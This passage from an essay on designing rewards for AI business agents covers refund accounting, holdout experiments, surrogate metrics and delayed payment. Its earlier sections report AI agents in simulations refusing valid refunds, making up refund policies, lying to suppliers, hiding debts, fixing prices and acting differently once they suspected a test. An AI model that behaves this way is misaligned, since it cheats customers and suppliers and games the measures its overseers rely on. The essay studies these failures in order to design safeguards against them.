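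The gain is small, but ignoring an email takes less work than paying a refund, so the cost of this cheat in the earlier cost inequality is negative. The simulation may understate how much a real business would lose by ignoring refund requests. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as the weekday, season, weather and price, and does not mention the machine's reputation. A real shop that never paid refunds would probably lose some customers, although a vending machine on a tourist street might lose very few.

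If a developer used the bank balance as a training reward, even a 1.5% gain from withholding refunds could teach the agent to do it habitually, unless larger differences in sales obscured that gain.

### Do the instructions explain the behaviour?

An agent told to do "whatever it takes" might reasonably treat the task as a game in which ruthless tactics are acceptable, so the results are weaker evidence about how an agent would behave under ordinary instructions. But GPT-5.5 had the same goal and paid every refund, so the instructions did not make refusing refunds inevitable. A business owner might also use such a phrase without meaning that the agent should cheat customers.

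Some models also acted on the belief that the customers weren't real. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment, apparently a refund, "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to persuade it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided easily detected misconduct more than seriously harmful misconduct.

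A later model's suspicions may have hurt its business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details of the paper that described it. It suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that a supplier's closure was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it ranked twelfth. Because it suspected the complaints were part of a test, its handling of them is a poor guide to how it would treat real customers.

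Newer models have not consistently become more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. An agent can still earn a lot in this simulation without deception. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score in the comparison, $15,515.

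The problem extends beyond a few models and beyond open refusal. Soltes and Jung (2026), at Harvard, tested 20 models and found that agents invented refund policies. Some agents also stopped considering refunds because thinking cost them money. An invented policy can make a refusal look legitimate to a customer who can't check the policy. If an agent stops considering requests, an auditor may not find any false statements.

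Computing costs matter most for small refunds. Suppose a customer asks for $2 and the agent must spend 10 cents of computing time to decide whether the request is valid. Refusing after careful thought lowers a profit score by 10 cents, paying lowers it by $2.10, and ignoring the request costs nothing. A firm that sensibly includes computing costs in the score therefore gives the agent a slight incentive to ignore customers rather than consider their requests fairly.

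### How accountants treat expected refunds

Under the international accounting standard IFRS 15 and its US counterpart, ASC 606, a seller records as revenue only the amount it expects to be entitled to, even if it has received more. It therefore estimates returns at the time of sale and leaves them out of revenue.

Suppose a shop sells 200 jackets at $50 each and expects customers to return ten. It receives $10,000 but books only $9,500 as revenue. The other $500 is a refund liability, the amount the shop expects to pay back. If each jacket cost the shop $30 and it can resell the returned ones, it also records a $300 asset for the jackets it expects to get back. If it later expects sixteen returns, it increases the liability by $300 and reduces revenue by the same amount.

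A principal could credit an agent in the same way, recording $47.50 for each jacket immediately and adjusting the total after the return period. The principal wouldn't have to wait for every refund before giving credit, although customers can still dispute charges through their banks after that period.

The estimate of returns needs to come from an honest source, because an agent that made its own would gain by predicting none. Past refunds are a poor guide if the firm used to refuse valid claims, because they understate how many customers were dissatisfied. Managers can also deliberately overestimate returns, setting aside too much in a good year and releasing the excess in a bad one. The case against Bristol-Myers Squibb included an allegation that it used such "cookie jar" reserves to meet its targets.

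A single refund rate for all sales would also be too crude for setting rewards. If the principal set aside 5% of every agent's revenue for refunds, an agent could sell poor goods with a 20% return rate and keep most of the credit until the adjustment. The principal should correct each agent's total using the refunds on that agent's sales, and base final credit on the corrected total.

### Subtracting what the firm owes

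The cash score is the sum of p − x over all sales, where p is the price and x is the refund an agent pays on each sale.

The earlier definition of net instead subtracts o, the refund owed, so the score is the sum of p − o. Someone other than the agent has to judge what is owed. Subtracting the refund owed removes the gain from withholding refunds, but it also means an agent could refund satisfied customers at the firm's expense to win good reviews, without lowering its own score.

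The principal can prevent both by subtracting the larger of x and o for each customer. For example, three agents each sell 500 drinks at $2. Each agent has 40 customers who receive faulty drinks and are owed $80 in total, and another ten who ask for refunds totaling $20 without a valid reason.

| What the agent does | Revenue minus refunds paid | Revenue minus refunds owed | Revenue minus the larger amount |
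|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nobody | $1,000 | $920 | $920 |
| Pays the 40 valid claims | $920 | $920 | $920 |
| Pays all 50 claims | $900 | $920 | $900 |

The agent that pays nobody ranks first on the cash score. Subtracting the larger amount ties it with the agent that pays only valid claims and puts the agent that pays everyone last.

The tie is still a problem, because paying takes some effort and the agent gains nothing from it. The principal can solve this by letting the reviewer approve refunds and having the payment system send them automatically. If the agent has to send the money, the principal can add a penalty for each valid refund not paid by a deadline. Suppose the agent values the effort of sending a refund at 5 cents, and the reviewer notices one unpaid refund in ten. The penalty must then exceed 50 cents, in addition to the deduction for the refund. The agent could treat a smaller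 penalty as an ordinary business expense, as in the purchasing experiment with the $2,400 fine.

The reviewer needs a refund policy written by the principal, so that an agent can't invent one. Refund requests should reach the reviewer directly. If a request counts as owed until the reviewer rejects it, an agent gains nothing by leaving it unread. The reviewer can check a random sample of requests and scale up the result, which keeps deductions correct on average but makes them less precise for any one agent.

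Some customers who are owed refunds never ask for them. An agent could hide the contact address or sell faulty goods mainly to tourists, who are unlikely to complain. A principal who deducted only the refunds customers requested would then deduct too little. Inspecting a random sample of the goods would help the principal estimate what is owed. If an inspector tests 50 drinks and finds four faulty ones, the best estimate is that 8% of sales deserve refunds, or $80 on $1,000 of sales. But with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

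A reviewer will sometimes be wrong, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a slightly melted chocolate bar is faulty. Random errors make the score noisier but do not reward the agent for refusing everyone a refund. It is more serious if the agent can influence the evidence, for example by changing a drink's recorded expiry date, so the reviewer should compare the agent's records with the supplier's.

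A net score can also favour an agent that avoids risk by doing very little, since an agent without customers owes no refunds. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents try to make a profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses with $1,000 per business. The rules required easy refunds and banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell them something). All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while a business selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

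This ranking is correct for a target that counts only profit over 77 hours, because the business with no sales lost less money. It is weak evidence of which agent would build a useful business, since advertising often costs money long before it brings in customers. Refund rules reduce one kind of cheating but don't make a short measuring period more informative.

### Harms that leave no refund owed

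Some debts to suppliers can be subtracted too. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had failed to charge it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments. The bank balance didn't show what was owed for these goods. If a reviewer subtracted everything the business owed, including unpaid bills, keeping the goods would not raise the score. Subtracting only customer refunds from revenue would miss these debts because revenue doesn't include the cost of stock.

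Lies during negotiation are harder to account for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another run, it paid $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

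On 1,000 cans, that difference would save $350, more than three times what Opus 5 apparently saved per Arena game by withholding refunds. The supplier agreed to the lower price and sent a correct invoice, so there is no unpaid bill to subtract. A profit target rewards the lie directly, and a revenue target rewards it indirectly if cheaper stock lets the agent lower its prices and sell more.

Price-fixing can raise revenue without giving customers grounds for a refund under an ordinary returns policy. After agreeing to coordinate prices, Opus 4.8 raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. If customers had bought the same number, $1,000 of sales would have become $1,340. The drinks would be as expected, the payments would settle, and an independent reviewer of refunds would have no reason to deduct the extra $340.

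The Arena cartels also show that paying refunds is a poor sign of general honesty. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid far more refunds than Opus 5, persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14 itself, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every report and never intervened.

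Opus 5.5 had the opposite record. It considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but refused refunds and lied to suppliers. A principal who tested only one of these behaviours could easily trust the wrong agent.

Preventing these harms requires controls on the agent's conduct as well as its revenue. A principal can block the agent's messages to competitors about prices and let a reviewer see the agent's negotiations with suppliers. If the agent quotes a competing offer, the reviewer can ask to see the original email. A rule could also exclude all revenue from a period in which the agent fixed prices, since it would be difficult to tell which sales the cartel affected.

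## How can gains that would have come anyway be subtracted?

Even revenue from entirely honest sales can overstate what an agent achieved, because some customers would have bought without the agent. To estimate how many, a principal can withhold the agent's work from a randomly chosen group of people, called a holdout. The incremental gain is the treated group's result minus the holdout's, adjusted for any difference in group size.

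Suppose a firm splits 10,000 people at random into two equal groups and lets an agent advertise to only one of them in December. In that group 300 people buy something, compared with 200 in the other group, the holdout, so the incremental gain is 100 buyers. If each group had 150 buyers in November, a before-and-after comparison would credit the agent with 150 buyers, because it includes the extra Christmas shoppers who also appeared in the holdout. Last-click attribution, which credits a sale to the advertisement the buyer clicked most recently, would credit the agent with 260 buyers if 260 of the 300 had last clicked on one of its advertisements.

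Last-click and similar rules also encourage an agent to look for people who are about to buy. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) gives the example of a website with two equally large groups of users. Everyone in group A buys with or without the advertisement, while the advertisement raises group B's purchase rate from zero to 50%. The advertiser bids $4 multiplied by the share of viewers who bought last time. The website therefore gets a bid of $4 if it shows the advertisement only to group A, where it has no effect, and $2 if it shows it only to group B.

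*Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) reports a field experiment with 208,538 consumers in which an advertising platform's bidding software targeted the people most likely to buy. The paper found no evidence that the advertisements worked better on those people, and it estimates that the targeting reduced the firm's profit.

### What happened when eBay stopped advertising

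eBay used to pay search engines to show its advertisements next to the ordinary, unpaid results. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report what happened when it stopped. In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for searches that included its own name on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, but continued on Google for comparison. It kept 99.5% of the visits, because people clicked on the free link to eBay instead. Someone who types "ebay shoes" is already on the way to eBay.

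eBay stopped advertising for 60 days on searches that did not include its name, in randomly chosen regions with about 30% of its US traffic. Sales there hardly changed. The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but eBay spent most of the money on frequent customers, who bought just as much without the ads.

A conventional analysis of eBay's spending and sales estimated a return of more than 4,000%, or about 1,600% after adjusting for region and date. The experiment estimated a return of –63% (95% confidence interval –124% to –3%), a loss of 63 cents on every dollar spent. The conventional estimates were so high because eBay's spending rose whenever more people searched for things to buy, and many of them would have bought from eBay anyway.

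A little-known firm might get much more from the same advertisements, since few people would find it without them. Other firms don't seem to have made much use of such evidence. Rao and Simonov studied how firms responded to the eBay result and found no correlation between the measured effect of a firm's advertising and its tendency to advertise later. One explanation they discuss is that the employees who decide on advertising may have different interests from the firm.

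### Why very large experiments can be inconclusive

eBay had enough customers to measure a loss, but most advertisers don't. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments by large US retailers and financial firms that cost $2.8 million in total. Most of them reached millions of customers. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

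The main reason is that spending varies so much between individuals. In any two weeks, most people buy nothing from a particular shop and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The standard deviation of spending, which measures how much individuals differ from the average, was typically about ten times the average. Advertising to one person costs only a few cents, so a campaign can be profitable even if it changes very few purchases, and a change that small is hard to detect amid so much variation.

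For two groups of N people each, a standard deviation of σ and a true effect of Δ per person, the expected t-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is

t = √(N/2) × Δ/σ

The number of people needed in each group is therefore

N = 2 × (tσ/Δ)²

An expected t of 3 gives about a 91% chance of detecting the effect in a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical retail campaign. People spend $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75, and the campaign costs 14 cents per person. If the campaign raises spending by 35 cents per person and half of that is gross profit, the firm gets back 17.5 cents for every 14 cents it spends, a return of 25%. Detecting this effect requires about 827,000 people in each group (2 × (3 × 75/0.35)²).

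That is enough only to show that the campaign had an effect. The campaign must raise spending by 28 cents to break even, so a firm has to detect a difference of 7 cents to know whether the campaign was profitable.

| Question | Difference in spending | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the campaign have any effect? | $0.35 | 827,000 |
| Was the return 25% or zero? | $0.07 | 20.7 million |
| Was the return 25% or 15%? | $0.028 | 129 million |

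The last experiment would need about three quarters of the US population. With a more realistic one million people in each group, an estimate of 35 cents would have a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 56 cents, which corresponds to a return between –49% and +99%. Only three of the 25 real experiments were powerful enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

These figures assume that half the people are in the holdout. Firms usually prefer a smaller holdout so that they lose fewer sales, but this reduces precision. With two million people in total, an equal split gives an expected t-statistic of 3.3, while a 10% holdout gives 2.0. With a 10% holdout, the firm would need 5.6 million people to reach 3.3.

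Noise also makes it risky to select agents by their measured gains. Suppose a firm tests fifty agents that have no effect, each with its own treated group and holdout of a million people. On average, the luckiest agent would appear to add about 24 cents per person, nearly enough to break even.

Sign-ups can be easier to measure than spending, because each person either joins or doesn't, and no single customer can distort the total. If an agent raises the share of people who join from 2% to 3%, about 4,400 people per group are enough to detect this. But that is a 50% increase, whereas the retail campaign raised spending by 5%. Detecting a 5% increase in sign-ups, from 2% to 2.1%, would take about 360,000 people per group.

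### How an agent could game the holdout

An agent that chooses the holdout can fill it with people who never buy. To prevent this, the principal should assign people at random, using code that the agent can't change, and keep each person in the same group throughout. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes such a system in a trial of an AI sales agent on 100 websites. Software calculated each visitor's group from an identifier and a value specific to the site. Before the trial, the team recorded visits without any agent for two months and checked the assignment system, which passed on 98 of the sites.

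The principal should count everyone randomly assigned to each group, including those the agent never reached. Random assignment is not enough if the agent chooses whose results to compare, because it might count only the people who saw its advertisements, who may be the keenest shoppers.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Meta, show how much this choice can matter in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. In experiments with a holdout, Meta's software selects an audience the same way for both groups, then shows people in the holdout a different advertisement just before they would have seen the one being tested. In 3,204 such experiments, only 0.16% of the differences in users' characteristics exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 181,890 A/B tests that compared campaigns without a holdout, the software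 sent different advertisements to different kinds of people, and 22% of the differences exceeded the threshold. An agent that compares two of its own campaigns without a holdout may be measuring which one reached better customers.

The agent can also raise its score by neglecting the holdout. If 5% of the treated group and 4% of the holdout would normally buy, the gain is one percentage point. If the agent answers the holdout's questions so slowly that only 2% buy, its apparent gain triples to three points while the firm loses sales. The principal can prevent this by having a separate system serve the holdout as usual and by hiding from the agent who is in it. If the agent runs the whole shop, hiding the holdout may be impossible. The principal can then compare the holdout's purchases with those of similar customers in a region where the agent does not work.

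An agent can also inflate the gain by pulling later sales forward, as in channel stuffing. A discount in March might bring 100 extra sales that month and 80 fewer in April, for a real gain of 20. An experiment that ends in March would credit the agent with 100. The principal should keep the holdout in place and count both groups' purchases through April, but the extra month will add noise from purchases unrelated to the discount.

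Sales that only move from one place to another are easier to exclude. If an agent persuades people to buy on the website instead of in a shop, its online sales rise but the firm gains nothing. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that a holdout won't count these sales as gains if the firm compares total purchases, wherever they happen.

Finally, an agent that analyses the experiment can search for a flattering result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, reports that an AI assistant sometimes recommended removing days with unfavourable results. One employee asked whether a treatment was statistically significant in any seven-day period. If a treatment has no effect, checking 20 independent periods gives a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant in a test with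 a 5% false-positive rate.

Reviewing the finished analysis may not reveal such a search. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), AI agents analysing employment data chose particular methods between 2 and 12.6 times as often when those methods gave the most significant results. Yet AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. Each choice was defensible by itself, and the bias appeared only across many analyses. The principal should therefore set the measure, the length of the experiment and the standard for success before the experiment begins, as Daley and colleagues recommend for product launch decisions. The principal should also have fixed code calculate the result.

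### Results from AI-run marketing

*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) shows how far clicks can diverge from sales. It tested agents that sent messages to inactive users of a delivery app. The trial covered 8.8 million users over 11 months, with 10% in a holdout group that received the app's usual messages.

| Change compared with the holdout | First 4 months, with marketers' help | Next 7 months, agents alone |
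|---|---|---|
| Days on which a user opened the app from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with a conversion, such as an order | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

The agents looked very successful by the first measure, but their effect on conversions was tiny, and in the later period it may have been zero. Their reward already included an estimate of incrementality, so agents rewarded only for clicks might have done even worse on conversions. All three researchers work for the company that makes the agents, which had no obvious reason to understate the agents' effect. The trial measured only what the agents added to the usual messages, so it doesn't show how they would compare with sending no messages.

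Tannenbaum reports a much larger effect for the sales agent. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with the agent than without one. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.1% to 14.9%, even though the experiment included 14.8 million visitors across all its groups. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

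Because experiments are expensive, some platforms run a limited number and use the results to predict the effects of other campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments. On campaigns outside its training data, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click figures. When trained on only 50 experiments, the model explained 37%, so a single firm could rarely build a good one. An agent can also influence some of the model's inputs, including clicks and last-click conversions, so an agent rewarded on the prediction might raise it without raising sales.

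### When to use a holdout

A holdout is most useful when many customers would probably have come anyway, such as when an agent advertises to people who search for the firm by name, revisit its website or already have something in their basket. The agent can then easily take credit for customers it didn't bring in and, as with Shawn Hogan's cookie stuffing, the other conditions don't detect it.

The condition can guide an agent only if the effect is large enough to measure. A firm with 10,000 potential customers could put 5,000 in each group and reliably detect an increase in sign-ups from 2% to 3%. But if spending varied as much as in the retail example, the firm could reliably detect only an increase of at least $4.50 per person, which is 64% of $7. A reward based on that measurement would mostly reflect chance, and training might reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing in a lucky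 month. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward* (Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm can learn to bid for incremental sales, but it needs many rounds of data to approach the best possible performance.

*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) considers experiments alone too noisy and coarse to divide credit, even though Amazon has far more data than most firms. A smaller firm can instead test a whole type of advertising once or twice a year and reduce every agent's credit accordingly. If 40% of the sales credited to search advertising would not have happened without it, a $10 credit becomes $4. An agent would still earn $4 for each person who was about to buy anyway, so the firm should also give no credit for the easiest cases, such as customers who searched for the firm by name.

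## What does it cost to put these measures in an agent's reward?

A holdout takes time and many customers, and the other conditions also require more than a gross count does. A firm that uses them to reward an agent has to wait for results, learn from few and noisy results, pay for audits, and collect more data about its users. The waits range from none to about four months.

| What the firm counts | Typical wait |
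|---|---|
| A sign-up | None |
| A sale after the EU withdrawal period | Usually 14 days |
| A purchase following a click on an advertisement | Up to a month |
| A retained user | 30 to 60 days |
| A card payment that the customer can no longer dispute | Often about 120 days |

Waiting slows down training, because a developer can't use a reward before it arrives. If every reward takes 30 days to arrive, the developer can complete only about 12 rounds of waiting and updating a year, however many sign-ups each round includes.

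Late rewards are also harder to learn from. Suppose an agent sends a new user a welcome email, three tips and a discount, and the user leaves on day 29. Training then discourages all five messages, even if four of them were good. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) calls this credit misattribution. Its method, BEACON, divides a task at milestones and rewards partial progress towards each one. On long tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents trained this way succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a standard method.

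Other recent work on language-model agents takes a similar approach. *TRACE* (2026) gives feedback on each turn of a long task, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final outcome is too coarse for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes methods for assigning credit in tasks as different as software engineering and emotional support.

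These methods mostly handle delays of many steps within one task, which a computer can often simulate quickly. Their results are weaker evidence about delays of weeks, because nobody can speed up a real customer's decision to stay. Milestones are also less reliable in growth work. Picking up an object may be a necessary part of a household task, but a user can complete a profile and still leave.

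### Estimating payments that haven't arrived

Advertisers want to use recent data to predict which clicks will lead to purchases. But recent data wrongly label some future buyers as non-buyers, as Yasui and Fujita (2020) explain in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*. Waiting makes the labels more accurate, but the data become out of date (Yang, Zhan and Li, 2020).

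Olivier Chapelle proposed an influential solution in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). The model estimates both the probability p that someone will eventually buy and how long buyers take. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a remaining buyer is equally likely to buy on any day. If the average delay is 1/λ days, the share of people who have bought by day t is p(1 − e^(−λt)). The probability that someone who hasn't bought by then will still do so is

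p e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p e^(−λt))

The numerator is the share of people who will buy later, and the denominator is the share who haven't bought yet. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that best match the purchases and non-purchases so far. Both values can vary with features of the user and the advertisement.

Suppose 20% of an agent's sign-ups will eventually pay, after an average of 10 days. By day 10, 12.6% have paid. Counting everyone else as a failure would underestimate the agent's success by more than a third. Chapelle's formula gives each person who hasn't paid an 8.4% chance of still doing so, which brings the estimate back to 20%. By day 30, that chance has fallen to 1.2%.

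*Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that such methods often assume a stable pattern of delays. An agent could exploit this assumption by offering a one-day coupon. With an average delay of 10 days, only 9.5% of eventual buyers normally pay on the first day, so a firm might multiply first-day payments by about 10.5 to predict the total. If 4% of an agent's users will ever pay, and the coupon gets all of those buyers to pay on the first day, the firm would predict that 42% will pay.

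Researchers are still working on the delay problem. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimate how a late purchase would have changed a model's parameters, so that a developer can correct the model without fully retraining it. Correcting the model this way takes less computation, but the developer still has to wait for the purchase.

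### Predicting retention from early behaviour

A firm can shorten the wait by using surrogates, which are early measurements that predict a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one prediction. The firm uses records of past users to learn how early behaviour predicts, for example, staying for six months. It then runs a short experiment, calculates the prediction for each user, and compares the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

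Suppose past records show that each extra visit in the first week adds 3 percentage points to a user's chance of staying, and a completed profile adds 10. If an agent raises first-week visits by 0.5 per user and the share of completed profiles by 4 percentage points, the predicted gain in retention is 1.9 percentage points (0.5 × 3 + 0.04 × 10).

The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. First, after adjusting for known characteristics, the treated and untreated groups must not differ in anything else that affects the outcome, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the later outcome (surrogacy). Third, the same early behaviour must predict the same later outcome in the past records and in the experiment (comparability).

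Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and built the index from three other locations. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index also gave accurate estimates of 18-month revenue. But choosing customers to target by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

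An agent can break the surrogacy assumption by raising the early measurement directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. If engagement at day 7 has predicted engagement at day 60, a team could send notifications every seven days. Engagement at day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement at day 60 as it did before.

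In the example with first-week visits, suppose an agent sends each user two notifications and gets two extra visits, which raises the predicted chance of staying by 6 points. If the firm pays $10 per predicted retained user, the agent earns an extra 60 cents per user, or $600 per 1,000 users, for messages that cost almost nothing. Actual retention may not have changed. The firm chose a retention condition to make such easy gains unprofitable, but paying on the surrogate makes them profitable again.

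Adding more surrogates helps only if the agent can't raise the new ones just as easily. Hidden differences between users also cause errors. People with more free time visit more often and stay longer, so the records exaggerate the effect of an extra visit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that early engagement can rise while long-term retention falls, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden differences. Such corrections account for these differences but don't stop an agent from looking for new ways to raise the prediction.

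A firm can give an agent provisional credit based on the surrogate, then correct that credit when the real outcome is known, as with expected refunds. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) takes a related approach, learning from early signs without assuming that they are perfect surrogates. The final correction must be large enough to remove what the agent gained from the prediction.

### When short and long tests disagree

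Participants in the workshop agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time. In a study of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers.

Notifications are one of the exceptions. In an experiment lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. These users spent less time on the app than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. An agent rewarded on the early result would have learned to keep sending the irrelevant notifications.

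In another Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer safeguards against low-quality content such as clickbait. After one month, they saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Google found a similar problem with ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied ads blindness, in which people become less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones. An ordinary A/B test mixes this change with the immediate effect of showing more ads.

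To separate the two, the researchers showed two groups different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had learned. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the new advertisements to a different random sample each day and compared these newcomers with people who had been seeing those advertisements all along.

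The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Short tests could have supported adding ads instead, since more ads bring in more money at first.

Facebook's users seem less sensitive to advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82% of advertisements increased time on the platform by only 6%. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) found that, in a nine-year experiment, people with and without advertisements didn't differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook. So a firm can't assume that Google's result applies to its own product.

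The Netflix figure is also less reassuring for an AI agent than for a product team, because it describes changes that people proposed for ordinary reasons. An agent rewarded on a two-week result would look for whatever raises that result most, including the rare changes that do harm later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues generally that a proxy needs testing under the selection pressure it will guide. A firm should therefore run some long experiments on the agent's own tactics, not only on past product changes.

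### Two systems that learn from retention

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, trains its recommendation system to shorten the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). The system adjusts how much weight it gives to predicted reactions, such as likes and watch time, when it chooses the next six videos.

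The researchers had to solve several problems to use return time as a reward. Events outside the app affect when people return, so they divided each return time by a predicted one. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so the researchers trained separate systems for more and less active users. The reward took hours or days to arrive, and by then the system had changed, which made training unstable. They therefore gave less weight to data that no longer matched the system's behaviour. They also added immediate rewards for watch time and interactions.

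After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than with the previous method, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Seven-day retention rose by only 0.063%, although the researchers consider even 0.01% statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale. A small firm couldn't detect such changes. The immediate rewards also bring back some of the incentive to maximise watch time.

Spotify used a longer period. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a system that recommends podcasts based on how often people are predicted to listen over the next 60 days. The paper compares measuring one recommendation's effect on a user's total listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health.

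The podcast recommender simplifies the problem by predicting only future listening to the podcast it recommends. It scores each podcast by multiplying the chance that a user will try it by one plus the number of later days on which the user is expected to return to it. If 10% of users would try podcast A and return on two days, its score is 0.3. If 6% would try podcast B but return on nine days, its score is 0.6, so the system recommends B. In an offline comparison, this approach needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general-purpose one.

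In a live test, Spotify made one recommendation to each user and followed them for 60 days. Among users for whom the methods could choose different podcasts, the new system increased listening to the recommended podcast by 81%, although fewer people tried it. That figure leaves out other podcasts, which people may have spent less time on. A larger experiment found improvements across the whole app.

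A firm could use the same idea by rewarding an agent for what happens to each user it signed up, instead of for the firm's total retention. This removes the noise from users the agent didn't sign up. But if several agents deal with the same user, the firm still has to decide how to divide the credit.

### Paying later to deter fraud

Delay also helps by giving the principal time to find cheating before paying. Edelman proposed it as a way to deter dishonest affiliates in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*. Shops that catch an affiliate cheating usually withhold only the commissions they haven't yet paid, so an affiliate with few costs has little to lose by trying.

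In Edelman's example, a shop has a 50% chance of catching a dishonest affiliate within one month and an 80% chance within three. Suppose the affiliate earns $100 a month in commission and spends $40 a month on traffic. If the shop pays monthly, the affiliate expects to receive $50 for the first month, a profit of $10. If the shop pays after three months, the affiliate spends $120 for a 20% chance of receiving $300, an expected loss of $60, so it's better off not joining.

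An honest affiliate will receive the $300 but has to wait for it, so Edelman suggests a bonus to make up for the wait. If 2% is enough, the shop pays $306. The bonus is worth $6 to an honest affiliate but only $1.20 to a dishonest one, who will probably never receive it. The shop can fund the bonus with the money it no longer loses to fraud.

Edelman (2009) estimated in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of fraud by paying affiliates later, without reducing its profit. The estimate comes from a model, not a trial. In Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*, a former sales director at an affiliate network objects that honest affiliates wouldn't wait two to four months when competitors pay sooner, and warns that advertisers in financial trouble could falsely claim fraud to avoid paying.

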